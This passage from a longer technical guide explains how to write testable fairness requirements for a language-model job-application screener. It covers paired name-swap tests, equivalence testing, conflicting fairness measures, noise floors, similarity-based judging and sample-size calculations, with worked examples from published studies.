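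The ordinary test for a difference is also poorly suited to showing that a system is fair. The starting assumption is that there is no difference, and the tester looks for evidence against it, so a company can pass by testing too few cases. Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing instead, a method that drug regulators use to check that two medicines have the same effect. Here the starting assumption is that the disparity is too large, and the company has to produce evidence that it is not.

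The tester calculates a confidence interval (the range of disparities that fit the data reasonably well) and compares it with the limit. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. The system passes if the whole interval lies within the limit and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

The screener's selection-rate ratio for one job advert was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.93. The company cannot tell from that advert alone whether the screener meets a limit of 0.8, which is why the third verdict matters. If the rates stayed the same, the company would need about 2,100 applicants before the whole interval fell below 0.8.

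For a paired test, the 95% interval extends on either side of the measured gap by roughly

1.96 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, d was about 6%. With that share and 2,000 pairs, the interval extends 1.1 percentage points each way, so a measured gap of 0.5 points would meet a limit of 2. With 200 pairs, it extends 3.4 points each way, and even a measured gap of zero would be inconclusive.

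The company has to make all these choices before it sees the results. Otherwise it could try several measures and limits and report the ones the screener happened to pass.

### The screener's requirement in full

The distribution company might begin with the requirement "the screener must treat all applicants fairly". The table shows one possible testable version. The entries are invented, and another employer could reasonably choose differently.

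| Element | Entry for the screener |
|---|---|
| People protected | Everyone who applies to be a warehouse shift supervisor at the company's US sites |
| Protected characteristics | Sex and race; separate requirements cover age, disability and religion |
| Justified attributes | Experience of supervising staff, safety certificates and availability for the advertised shifts, all as evidence of ability to do the job |
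| Known proxies, not to affect the score | Names, postcodes, career gaps, dialect, and colleges or clubs associated with one group |
| Notions of fairness | A: counterfactual fairness when only the name changes. B: demographic parity among real applicants, within a limit |
| Use and instructions covered | First screening of written applications, with version 12 of the instructions, the current supervisors' guide and profiles, and a cutoff of 70 |
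| Measures and limits | A: the shares passing under the two sets of names differ by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. B: the selection-rate ratio is above 0.8 |
| Reason for the limits | A: large US employers contacted white-named applicants 2.1 points more often than Black-named ones. B: the four-fifths rule |
| Sample and confidence level | A: 2,000 past applications for each comparison, each under two names. B: all applicants over 12 months, and at least 2,100. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval must lie within the limit |
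| Model version | The provider's dated version, recorded with every score |
| Person responsible | The head of recruitment; someone outside the recruitment team reviews the results |
| After a failure | A: recruiters read every application until a new version passes. B: the company finds out which attributes cause the gap and whether they are justified |
| Events that require a new test | Any change to the model, instructions, documents or cutoff; a new kind of job; a change in the law; 12 months since the last test |

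The requirement includes two notions because a name test misses penalties for career gaps, while selection rates can hide biases that cancel out.

Limit A applies to the average, so it doesn't protect every individual. With enough pairs, GPT-oss-120b would meet the limit even though its answer often changed with the name, because the changes favoured neither group. A stricter company could also limit the share of applications whose result changes with the name, after allowing for changes that occur even when it sends the same application twice.

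### Fairness measures that conflict

The company can't add every fairness measure to the list, because some of them are mathematically incompatible. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

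Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they were connected. The argument needs four quantities, which can be calculated for each group:

- The **base rate**, p, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The **false-positive rate**, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program rates as high risk.
- The **false-negative rate**, FNR, is the share of people who reoffend but whom the program rates as low risk.
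- The **positive predictive value**, PPV, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them as high risk. These correct ratings make up a share PPV of all high-risk ratings. The number of wrong high-risk ratings is therefore the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

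FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false-positive rates (FPR) must also differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
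| Of those, rated high risk | 400 | 240 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 100 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |

People in group 1 who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as their counterparts in group 2, although the rating is equally reliable in both groups. A developer could instead set both error rates to 20% in both groups. The predictive value would then fall to 63% in group 2 while staying at 80% in group 1, so a high-risk rating would be wrong much more often for people in group 2. Predictive value and error rates can both be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

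Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference in reoffending would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The observed gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. The reoffending rates may be skewed, since they depend on which offences the police detect and record.

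The choice between these measures depends on how mistakes affect people. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer prison sentence, the false-positive rate measures how often people who would not have reoffended are punished as if they would. If the rating leads to extra help, false negatives may matter more. Chouldechova considers equal rates of high-risk ratings across groups hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, but thinks equal selection rates suit employment and college admissions well.

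The choice of fairness measure also depends on what the organisation can find out. To calculate the screener's false-negative rate, the company would have to know how many rejected applicants would have made good supervisors. It never sees them work, so it couldn't test a requirement based on that rate unless it sometimes hired people the screener had rejected. It can calculate selection rates and run paired tests without that information.

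### When identical treatment is the wrong requirement

A paired test assumes that the right answer is the same for both groups. That is reasonable when the difference is a name on a supervisor's application, but not in some other settings. A blind applicant, for example, may need a different format or more time for an online assessment, and giving everyone the same version would exclude her. The company's requirement on disability would therefore have to include both different treatment during the assessment and a rule that asking for it must not affect the score.

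Medicine has many such cases, because symptoms, risks and recommended treatments can vary with sex and age. Anterior, a US company, makes software built on language models that helps health insurers check whether a treatment meets their criteria before they agree to pay for it. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, tested their own company's product on 7,166 cases. They compared how often the software disagreed with trained nurses in each group, and set in advance a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference between groups. They rejected equal approval rates as a goal because the medical criteria can differ between groups for good reasons.

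The software disagreed with the nurses in 5.8% of women's cases and 6.3% of men's, and the confidence interval was well within the limit. Race was available for only 920 cases. After adjustment for the medical guideline and the patient's sex, the interval for race ran from −4.7 to 5.5 points, so Selvaraj and colleagues called that result inconclusive.

Their measure has two weaknesses that a better requirement could avoid. It counts wrongful approvals and unnecessary referrals to a person together, so one group could suffer most of the delays even if the groups' totals matched. It also treats the nurses' decisions as correct, so it would miss any bias the software shares with them.

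The law also sometimes requires or permits different treatment. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models recognise such cases. One question asks which item a clothing shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A model that ignored all differences between groups could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks that the paper reviews.

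Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the correct answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups the same. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

where A is the number of questions on which the model correctly singles out a group, and W is the number on which it singles one out when it should treat both the same. A model with A = 600 and W = 200 would score 0.60 and 0.75. The second score is needed because a model could raise the first simply by distinguishing between groups more often. Random guessing gives one-third on both.

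Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" when told to be fair. Adding "treat everyone equally" to a medical or legal assistant's instructions could therefore make its answers less accurate.

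Newer work suggests that models often have information about the relevant differences but don't use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. Their two-step method first asks the model whether group membership should matter in the situation, then asks for a decision based on that answer. They compared it with four other prompting methods on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and four sets of Wang and colleagues' questions. The two-step method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

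That score alone can't show whether the method also led models to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues also found that supplying the correct answer to the first step did not always improve the final decision. Still, the order of the steps suits people who write requirements, because they can first decide when a difference matters and then what a test should expect.

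Some of these decisions are matters of fact, and others are value judgements. The hijab question can be answered from the law. Another question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the share of Black Americans among management analysts. The benchmark treats "yes" as correct, but many people would disagree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to pick only the question sets whose values suit their purpose, rather than average all eight.

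### What organisations write down

Organisations seem to write far more about correcting bias than about specifying fairness. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) examined blogs, reports and technical articles published outside academic journals. From 400 search results, it kept 65 articles and extracted 686 relevant passages. The table shows the five most common topics in the passages about managing fairness during software development.

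| Topic | Passages |
|---|---|
| Training models and reducing bias | 55 |
| Monitoring and evaluation in use | 31 |
| Collecting and preparing data | 30 |
| Requirements and policy | 14 |
| Fairness testing | 9 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that practice is mostly reactive, and that fairness gets most of its attention during and after model development. The definitions they found tended to be general. Eighteen passages defined fairness as non-discrimination or equal treatment, while only eight used statistical criteria that a tester could calculate.

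These counts measure what people publish, which may differ from what companies do. Firms have little reason to publish their internal requirements, while a technique for reducing bias makes a good blog post. But *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) describes the same problem: knowledge about fairness is scattered across law, ethics and engineering, which leads to requirements too vague to check. It adds that practitioners often disagree about which notion of fairness applies.

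### Generating tests from a requirement

One way to make requirements precise is to write them in a form that software can read. *A DSL for Testing LLMs for Fairness and Bias* (Morales, Clarisó and Cabot, 2024) presents LangBiTe, a free tool that generates tests of language models from written requirements. The user fills in a set of fields, including the ethical concern, the communities to compare and the reason for the requirement. The tolerance field sets the minimum share of tests that the model has to pass. The delta field sets the largest acceptable difference between communities when the model gives a number for each, such as a probability of getting a loan.

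One of their requirements covers religious prejudice. It names Christians, Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus and Jews, with a tolerance of 90% and a delta of 2 percentage points. LangBiTe then works in four steps:

1. It selects question templates about religion from its library.
2. It fills the gaps in each template with the communities. A template that compares two religions produces 20 questions, because each of the five can come first with any of the other four second.
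3. It sends the questions to the model and applies a pass/fail rule to each answer.
4. It compares the share of tests passed with the tolerance.

The user can also choose whether to ask how the world is or how it should be. "Are black people discriminated against?" and "Should black people be discriminated against?" need different answers, and a test that treated them as the same question would penalise a model for describing discrimination accurately.

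The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology used LangBiTe to compare models in March 2024, with seven requirements and 316 templates. The tests took less than an hour per model. On religion, Llama 2 70B passed 92% of its tests and GPT-4 passed 87%, so only Llama met the 90% tolerance. The published results highlight every score above 75% as good, a standard GPT-4 also meets.

A team can run the same requirements on a new model without rewriting them, according to Modeling Languages, a website about software modelling. Adding a language takes more work than changing the model. LangBiTe has over 300 templates in each of English, Spanish and Catalan, but *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) notes that each new one requires native speakers.

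LangBiTe would cover only part of the screener's requirement. Its forms have no fields for justified attributes, a confidence level or a person responsible. Many of its templates are direct questions about groups, and Morales and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can miss a model's biases, as Bai and colleagues found. A team can add its own templates, so the company could replace "Are men smarter than women?" with a supervisor's application with a placeholder for the name.

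### The moral choice inside a number

A precise requirement can make a moral choice look like a technical setting. Morales and colleagues describe a team whose training data represents racial groups unevenly and that can't get more data. The team requires 95% of its tests for gender bias to pass, but only 80% of its tests for racial bias. It tolerates four times the failure rate for race because racial bias is harder for it to fix. The people affected may not think that reason is good enough.

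Other limits contain similar choices. Anterior's limit of 5 percentage points is loose because its software disagreed with the nurses in only about 6% of cases, so one group's rate could be almost double another's and still meet the limit. Huang and Hooker tested whether 34 car insurers in Illinois used the risk level of a neighbourhood partly as a stand-in for race. They flagged an insurer if the apparent effect of risk on its prices changed by more than 10% once they took the neighbourhood's racial make-up into account. They flagged one insurer at 10.2% and cleared another at 9.3%, and they describe the 10% threshold as their own judgement.

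A team that promises only to "minimise bias" still has to decide how much bias to accept before it releases its software, but nobody outside the team can see what it decided. If the team writes down 95% and 80%, a colleague, regulator or customer can ask why the numbers differ. When the Luxembourg institute published its comparison, people wanted to know which questions it had used and how it had judged the answers. LangBiTe's reports include every question and answer, so critics can check them. This scrutiny works only if people outside the team can see the requirement and someone has to respond to them.

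A critic could challenge the screener's limit of 2 percentage points in this way. The company based it on the racial gap among large US employers, but the critic could object that matching employers who discriminate is a poor standard. If the company halved the limit to 1 point, it would need about four times as many pairs to get an equally clear result, or 8,000 for each comparison. Sending that many applications to a language model costs little, so the company would find it hard to defend the looser limit because of the expense.

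## How to build and run a fairness test

Under requirement A in the distribution company's list, changing the name on an application must not move the pass rate by 2 percentage points or more. To check this, someone has to choose the applications, change the names, run both versions through the screener with fixed settings, decide what counts as a different answer, and estimate how much of the difference could be chance. A poor choice at any step can produce a false disparity or hide a real one.

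### Writing the test down

Software testers record each test as a test case so that others can repeat it. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adapts the standard test-case fields to language models and presents a testing tool called CAFFE. The table applies the adapted fields to the screener, using invented entries.

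| Field | Meaning | Entry for the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique name for the test | A-race-01 |
| Prompt intent | The purpose of the request | Rate an applicant's fit for the supervisor's job |
| Context and history | What the model receives before the request | Version 12 of the instructions, the supervisors' guide, three past profiles, no earlier messages |
| Prompts | The inputs to compare | 2,000 past applications, each under a white-sounding and a Black-sounding name |
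| Test steps | What the tester does | Send the versions in random order, record every score, compare the pass rates |
| Expected fairness level | The limit for a pass | The whole 95% confidence interval lies within 2 points either way |
| Actual fairness level | The measured result | Gap of 0.6 points, interval from −0.5 to 1.7 |
| Status | Pass or fail | Pass |
| Test environment | The model version and its settings | The provider's dated version, with the settings the screener uses |

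In CAFFE, each pair of prompts is a separate test case. The screener needs a single test case covering all 2,000 pairs because requirement A limits the average gap.

The context has to be identical for both versions. In a pilot for *Instability Floors*, the model declined a request about one patient description, and the researchers sent it again with extra wording that they didn't add for the other descriptions. They then had to discard two apparent differences between patients, because the extra wording could have caused them.

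The most important setting is usually temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word. This makes results more repeatable, but testers should use the same temperature as the real software. Suppose a name lowers the probability of a "yes" from 51% to 49%. At temperature 0, the name changes the answer from "yes" to "no" every time, while at a normal setting it lowers the share of "yes" answers by only about 2 percentage points.

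### Changing one cue at a time

The simplest way to write test inputs is to fill in templates, as LangBiTe does. Templates are easy to check, but they cover only the situations and phrasings their writers thought of. A grammar assembles sentences from rules, for example by joining a person, an occupation, an income level and a feeling. It can produce thousands of sentences, though few sound like something a user would write. Mutation starts with an existing text and changes a detail, such as replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" or "young" with "elderly".

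All three can miss bias against people who belong to two groups at once. For example, a test that varied only race would have missed the opposite effects that An and colleagues found for Black men and Black women. Tests can vary several attributes together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) lists eight attributes with three to five values each, which allow 120,000 combinations.

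GenFair starts from templates, varies the groups in them, applies mutations, and then sets attributes such as age to extreme values. Srinivasan and Abdel compared it with plain templates and with a grammar-based method called ASTRAEA, using 7,000 starting sentences for each. They counted a fault when changing the person described also changed the emotional tone of the model's answer.

| Method | Faults, GPT-4 | Faults, Llama 3 |
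|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 73% | 69% |
| Templates | 54% | 51% |
| ASTRAEA | 39% | 36% |

A higher fault rate is better only if the faults are real, and some of GenFair's pairs differ in ways that ought to affect the response. One pair compares a female beginner engineer with a male senior engineer, both asking for career advice. In another, a nurse "is recognized" for excellent care in one version and "is not recognized" in the other, but GenFair still counts a change of tone as a fault. Srinivasan and Abdel also give the temperature as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another, so a reader can't tell which setting produced the results.

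CAFFE uses a language model to write the test inputs. It starts from 1,508 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, each reduced to a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. GPT-4o mini then turns each stereotype into pairs of questions or instructions. Parziale and colleagues settled on 12 pairs per stereotype because further pairs added little new vocabulary. That is a sensible way to save money, but varied vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the prompts cover the situations in which people will use the software.

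In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a two-stage method for testing hiring software. A model first writes résumés with no personal details, then adds those details while keeping the qualifications the same. The invented candidates include both suitable and unsuitable people for the job. A test with only good candidates might miss software that discriminates by promoting unqualified members of a favoured group.

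Their example is weaker than the method. Each of its nine altered versions changes two to four cues at once, so a difference in results can't be traced to any one cue. One of the cues is whether the candidate speaks English or Arabic as well as French, which may be a real qualification. They also propose to check that qualifications stayed the same by comparing each version's job-matching score. But they use the same score to look for bias, so a biased score would look like a change in qualifications.

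The distribution company can avoid most of these problems by using real past applications and changing only the name. It has to change the name everywhere, including in the email address and any reference letter. It can then run an ordinary text comparison to confirm that nothing else differs.

### Testing the whole application

CAFFE tests a model by itself. *Instability Floors* did too, using a clinical agent with no document retrieval, guardrails or checks on the orders it placed. But applicants deal with the whole screener, so the company should submit test applications through the form applicants use, on a separate copy of the system, and record which ones would reach the recruiter.

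Yashwant and colleagues tested a longer chain of this kind. One model summarises each résumé under headings such as role and skills, another turns the summary into numbers, and the software ranks candidates by how closely those numbers match the job. The summary might leave out an applicant's name, which would keep the name from affecting the ranking. But it might also describe the same experience less favourably for some applicants, and a test that started from finished summaries would miss that difference.

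A test of the model alone is still useful because it takes less work and helps locate the source of a problem. If the model treats both names alike and the screener doesn't, the company should look for the cause in the instructions, the retrieved documents and the code.

### Repeated outputs and the noise floor

A model can give different answers to the same request. Before testers can interpret a difference between groups, they need to know the noise floor, which is how much outputs differ when nothing relevant has changed.

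*Instability Floors* measured the noise floor for six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, such as whether to admit them. The main model handled every case ten times under identical conditions, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. Across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. The main model's rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Each team therefore has to measure the noise floor of its own software, separately for each decision.

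Setting the temperature to 0 removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they accessed over the internet still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. One likely reason is that providers process requests in varying batches, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change a close decision. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise, but testers should do this only if the real software also takes a majority vote.

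The share of pairs with different decisions, often called the flip rate, is a poor measure of bias even when the noise floor is known. Suppose the screener passes an application with probability p under the name Emily and q under the name Lakisha. If the tester sends each version once, the chance that the results differ is

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

If a model gives a favorable answer with probability p when the name in a prompt is Emily and q when it is Lakisha, the noise floor for each name is the probability that two independent runs of the same prompt disagree. This is 2p(1 − p) for Emily and 2q(1 − q) for Lakisha. The flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the name is swapped, exceeds the average noise floor by only (p − q)². If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the average noise floor is 49% and the flip rate is 50%, so a disadvantage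 of ten percentage points is almost invisible. A flip rate near the noise floor is therefore no evidence of fairness. The tester has to check whether the changes favor one name more often than the other, as McNemar's test does.

Repeating identical requests also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary with changes in wording that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%. In a separate test of triage questions on two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the random variation between repeated outputs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

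The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the cue does. On one triage question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% altered 14%. For the screener, a good comparison is replacing one white-sounding name with another, such as Emily with Anne.

### Judging what comes back

An exact decision is the easiest output to judge, since the application either passes or doesn't. But decisions can hide small effects, so a tester should also record scores or probabilities where the software provides them. Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female cut the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40% on average.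 This usually did not change the answer because the model already gave one option a very high probability.

Free-text answers are much harder to compare, because two good answers to an applicant's question can share few words, and two nearly identical ones can differ in a single important word.

Many tools compare answers by semantic similarity. They run both answers through an embedding model and measure how nearly the resulting lists of numbers point in the same direction:

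similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means exactly the same direction. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that this score responds more to changes in wording than in meaning. An instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness scored 0.96 against an instruction to administer it. A working system that used such scores to catch changed instructions missed all 56 that Frias tried. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also notes that similarity scores mainly reflect topic and don't capture negation. A chatbot could tell Emily that she is eligible and Lakisha that she isn't, and the two answers could easily pass a fairness test based on this score.

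The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. Parziale and colleagues applied several measures to the same 10,858 pairs of answers from GPT-4o mini and failed any pair that scored below 0.9. A measure based on which words tend to occur together failed 75% of pairs, while one based on a language model's embeddings failed at most 6.3%. They chose the measure that failed the most pairs, but nobody had established which pairs were unfair, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that this measure detects unfairness better.

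This choice affects CAFFE's main claim, that it improves the detection of fairness violations by "up to 60%" over an earlier method introduced in *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023). The table shows the share of tests that Llama 2 failed under each method.

| Task | METAL | CAFFE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is toxic | 32% | 94% | 62 points |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 68% | 99% | 31 points |
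| Answering questions | 92% | 92% | None |

The "60%" is the difference in percentage points on the toxicity task. Parziale and colleagues used METAL's published figures rather than rerunning it, and the two tools used different inputs and different rules for failing a model. On the toxicity task, METAL added a sentence about the user's group and failed the model if its label changed, for example from toxic to non-toxic. CAFFE failed the model if the similarity between its two answers was below 0.9. So the comparison shows that CAFFE fails more answers, but not that it finds more discrimination.

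Sentiment rules compare how positive two answers are, and tone rules compare emotions such as anger or fear. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, reports that tone picks up subtler differences than sentiment. Both kinds of rule are suited to investigating complaints about rude or discouraging replies, but they would miss a friendly answer that gives one applicant the wrong deadline.

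People can judge meaning, but they are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the model Opus 4.8 judged which group each answer favoured and agreed with a human on 98.8% of 720 answers. On answers the human considered equal, the model erred three times in each direction. However, the human was one of the researchers and knew what they hoped to find. In *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark of disability bias, three model judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.86.

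A model judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini judged the same 200 answers twice at temperature 0, and its verdict on whether the answer contained a stereotype changed for 12 of them. A judge can also be biased. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes checking for this by attaching a false label about the writer's age, gender or ethnicity to an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. Testers can reduce the risk of bias by removing names before giving the answers to the judge.

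A narrower question often avoids the problem. The company can ask whether each chatbot answer gives the correct deadline and mentions the right to request help with the form, rather than whether two answers are equally good.

### What a failure rate of 79% means

Fuzzing is a technique in which a program feeds software many altered inputs to find failures. In *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models*, Vasconcelos and Canedo (2026) used it to test GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek for six ethical risks, with 8,880 cases in Brazilian Portuguese. The two highest failure rates came from tests that changed one detail about a person.

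| | Protected attribute | Irrelevant attribute |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Gender, ethnicity or age | Hobby, pet, taste in music and so on |
| Pairs of answers | 840 | 1,080 |
| Fails if similarity is below | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Fails if sentiment differs by more than | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Fails if the decision changes | Not checked | Yes |
| Median similarity | 0.8039 | 0.8305 |
| Failure rate | 79.17% | 70.00% |

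A pair fails whenever its two answers differ enough, whichever group gets the better one, so the 79.17% figure doesn't prove that the models discriminate in four cases out of five. The median similarity is 0.8039, which means nearly half the pairs fall below the 0.80 threshold, and a slightly lower threshold would have passed many of them. Vasconcelos and Canedo adapted the 0.80 from the four-fifths rule, but that rule compares selection rates and doesn't cover how similar two answers of 3,000 characters should be.

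The researchers consider whether their threshold is too sensitive to ordinary variation, but they think real differences in treatment are a more likely explanation for the failures, because most came from a similarity measure that is less affected by surface wording. Their other test weakens that view, since changing a hobby or a pet produced answers that were almost as dissimilar.

The 70% failure rate for irrelevant changes is the study's closest measure of a noise floor, but it is rough because the two tests used different rules and scenarios. Of the 756 failures after an irrelevant change, the study attributes 478 to a changed decision, which the protected-attribute test never checked. The other 278 failed on similarity or sentiment. Without the check on decisions, the failure rate for irrelevant changes could be anywhere from 26% to 70%. Protected attributes might therefore add anywhere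 from 9 to more than 50 percentage points to the noise, and the stricter limits would explain some of that increase.

So the study doesn't settle whether these models discriminate. It does suggest they are erratic, since 44% of the irrelevant changes altered a decision about something like credit or a job. That figure may be inaccurate, though, because a program identified the decisions by searching for certain words, and nobody checked its results by hand.

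Vasconcelos and Canedo saved every answer so that they could apply new rules without paying for new answers. They could still use the saved answers to make a better comparison by checking decisions in both tests, applying the same limits, and counting how often each group got the better result.

### How many pairs to test

A tester who knows roughly how often paired decisions differ can work out how many pairs to run. Let g be the smallest gap worth detecting and d, again, the share of discordant pairs. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g. The number of pairs needed is then approximately

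n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, the race gap was 2.12 points and 5.8% of pairs were discordant. With g = 0.0212 and d = 0.058,

n = [0.472 + 0.202]² / 0.000449 ≈ 1,010

| Gap to detect | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 points | 5.8% | about 1,010 |
| 2.12 points | 20% | about 3,490 |
| 0.5 points | 5% | about 15,700 |

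Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Noise also increases that number, since it adds discordant pairs that favour neither group. An early estimate of d from a few cases can be badly wrong. In *Instability Floors*, the main model's noise floor was 13.6% with four patients and 8.7% with sixteen.

Requirement A needs a separate calculation, because the company has to show that the gap is small. With 2,000 pairs, 6% of them discordant, the screener would pass about 91% of the time if the true gap were zero, but only about 45% of the time if the true gap were 1 point, which is well within the limit. A company that expects a small gap should test more pairs than the minimum.

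The formula counts independent applications. Sending one application 20 times gives the company a better estimate for that application but no information about the others. Vasconcelos and Canedo made their 840 protected-attribute pairs from 14 starting scenarios, with 20 variants of each on three models. They calculated their confidence interval, 76.3% to 81.8%, as if all 840 pairs were independent, so it is probably too narrow.

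### Controls

A test also needs to be checked, for example by making a change that shouldn't matter and confirming that the test finds nothing. Yang and colleagues made patients one year older and asked the model whether each patient was male. Four of their five measures showed no more effect than paraphrasing did, and the fifth was borderline. Yashwant and colleagues got a borderline warning for their neutral résumés, which had no demographic change. That warning can't be evidence of bias, so it casts doubt on similar warnings for the altered résumés.

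The opposite check is to plant a disparity and confirm that the test finds it, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with triage rankings. The company could make a copy of the screener that passes applications with Black-sounding names 3 percentage points less often. If the test doesn't detect this, a clean result for the real screener is weak evidence that it is fair. Yang and colleagues did a similar check without planting a disparity. They swapped the patient's gender and asked again whether the patient was male, a question whose answer should change. The smaller of their two models changed its answer 87% of the time.

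The company should send the two versions in random order and record the time of each request. If it sends all the Emily applications on Monday and all the Lakisha ones on Tuesday, and the provider changes the model overnight, any resulting difference in outcomes could look like racial bias. If the software compares several applicants in one request, the company should also shuffle their positions.

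A test with many comparisons will produce some false alarms. At 5% significance, 120 comparisons with no real differences would produce about six on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues applied it within groups of 12 when they reanalysed an earlier medical study, and only 5 of their 120 tests remained significant. All five involved more expressive language, and none involved gender.

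Bonferroni is strict and can miss real effects. Yashwant and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the k smallest as findings. Suppose a company makes ten comparisons and the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, with the rest above 0.05. Bonferroni's limit is 0.005, so it keeps only one finding. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three, because the third p-value is below its limit of 0.015 but the fourth is above its limit of 0.020. With either method, the company has to count every comparison, including those it leaves out of its report.

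## What changes to data, models and software can repair

When the screener fails its fairness test, the repairs available to an organization depend on which parts it controls. The provider controls the training text and the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A deployer can also change the weights if it runs an open model on its own computers, but if it uses a commercial model over the internet, it can change only the software around the model. A trial of any repair has to measure the remaining gap and check whether the repair damaged anything else, such as the model's general ability.

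### Changing the training examples

Rebalancing changes how much each training example counts. Suppose the distribution company trains a small model on 100 past applications, 60 from men and 40 from women, and it hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. A common method gives each example the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

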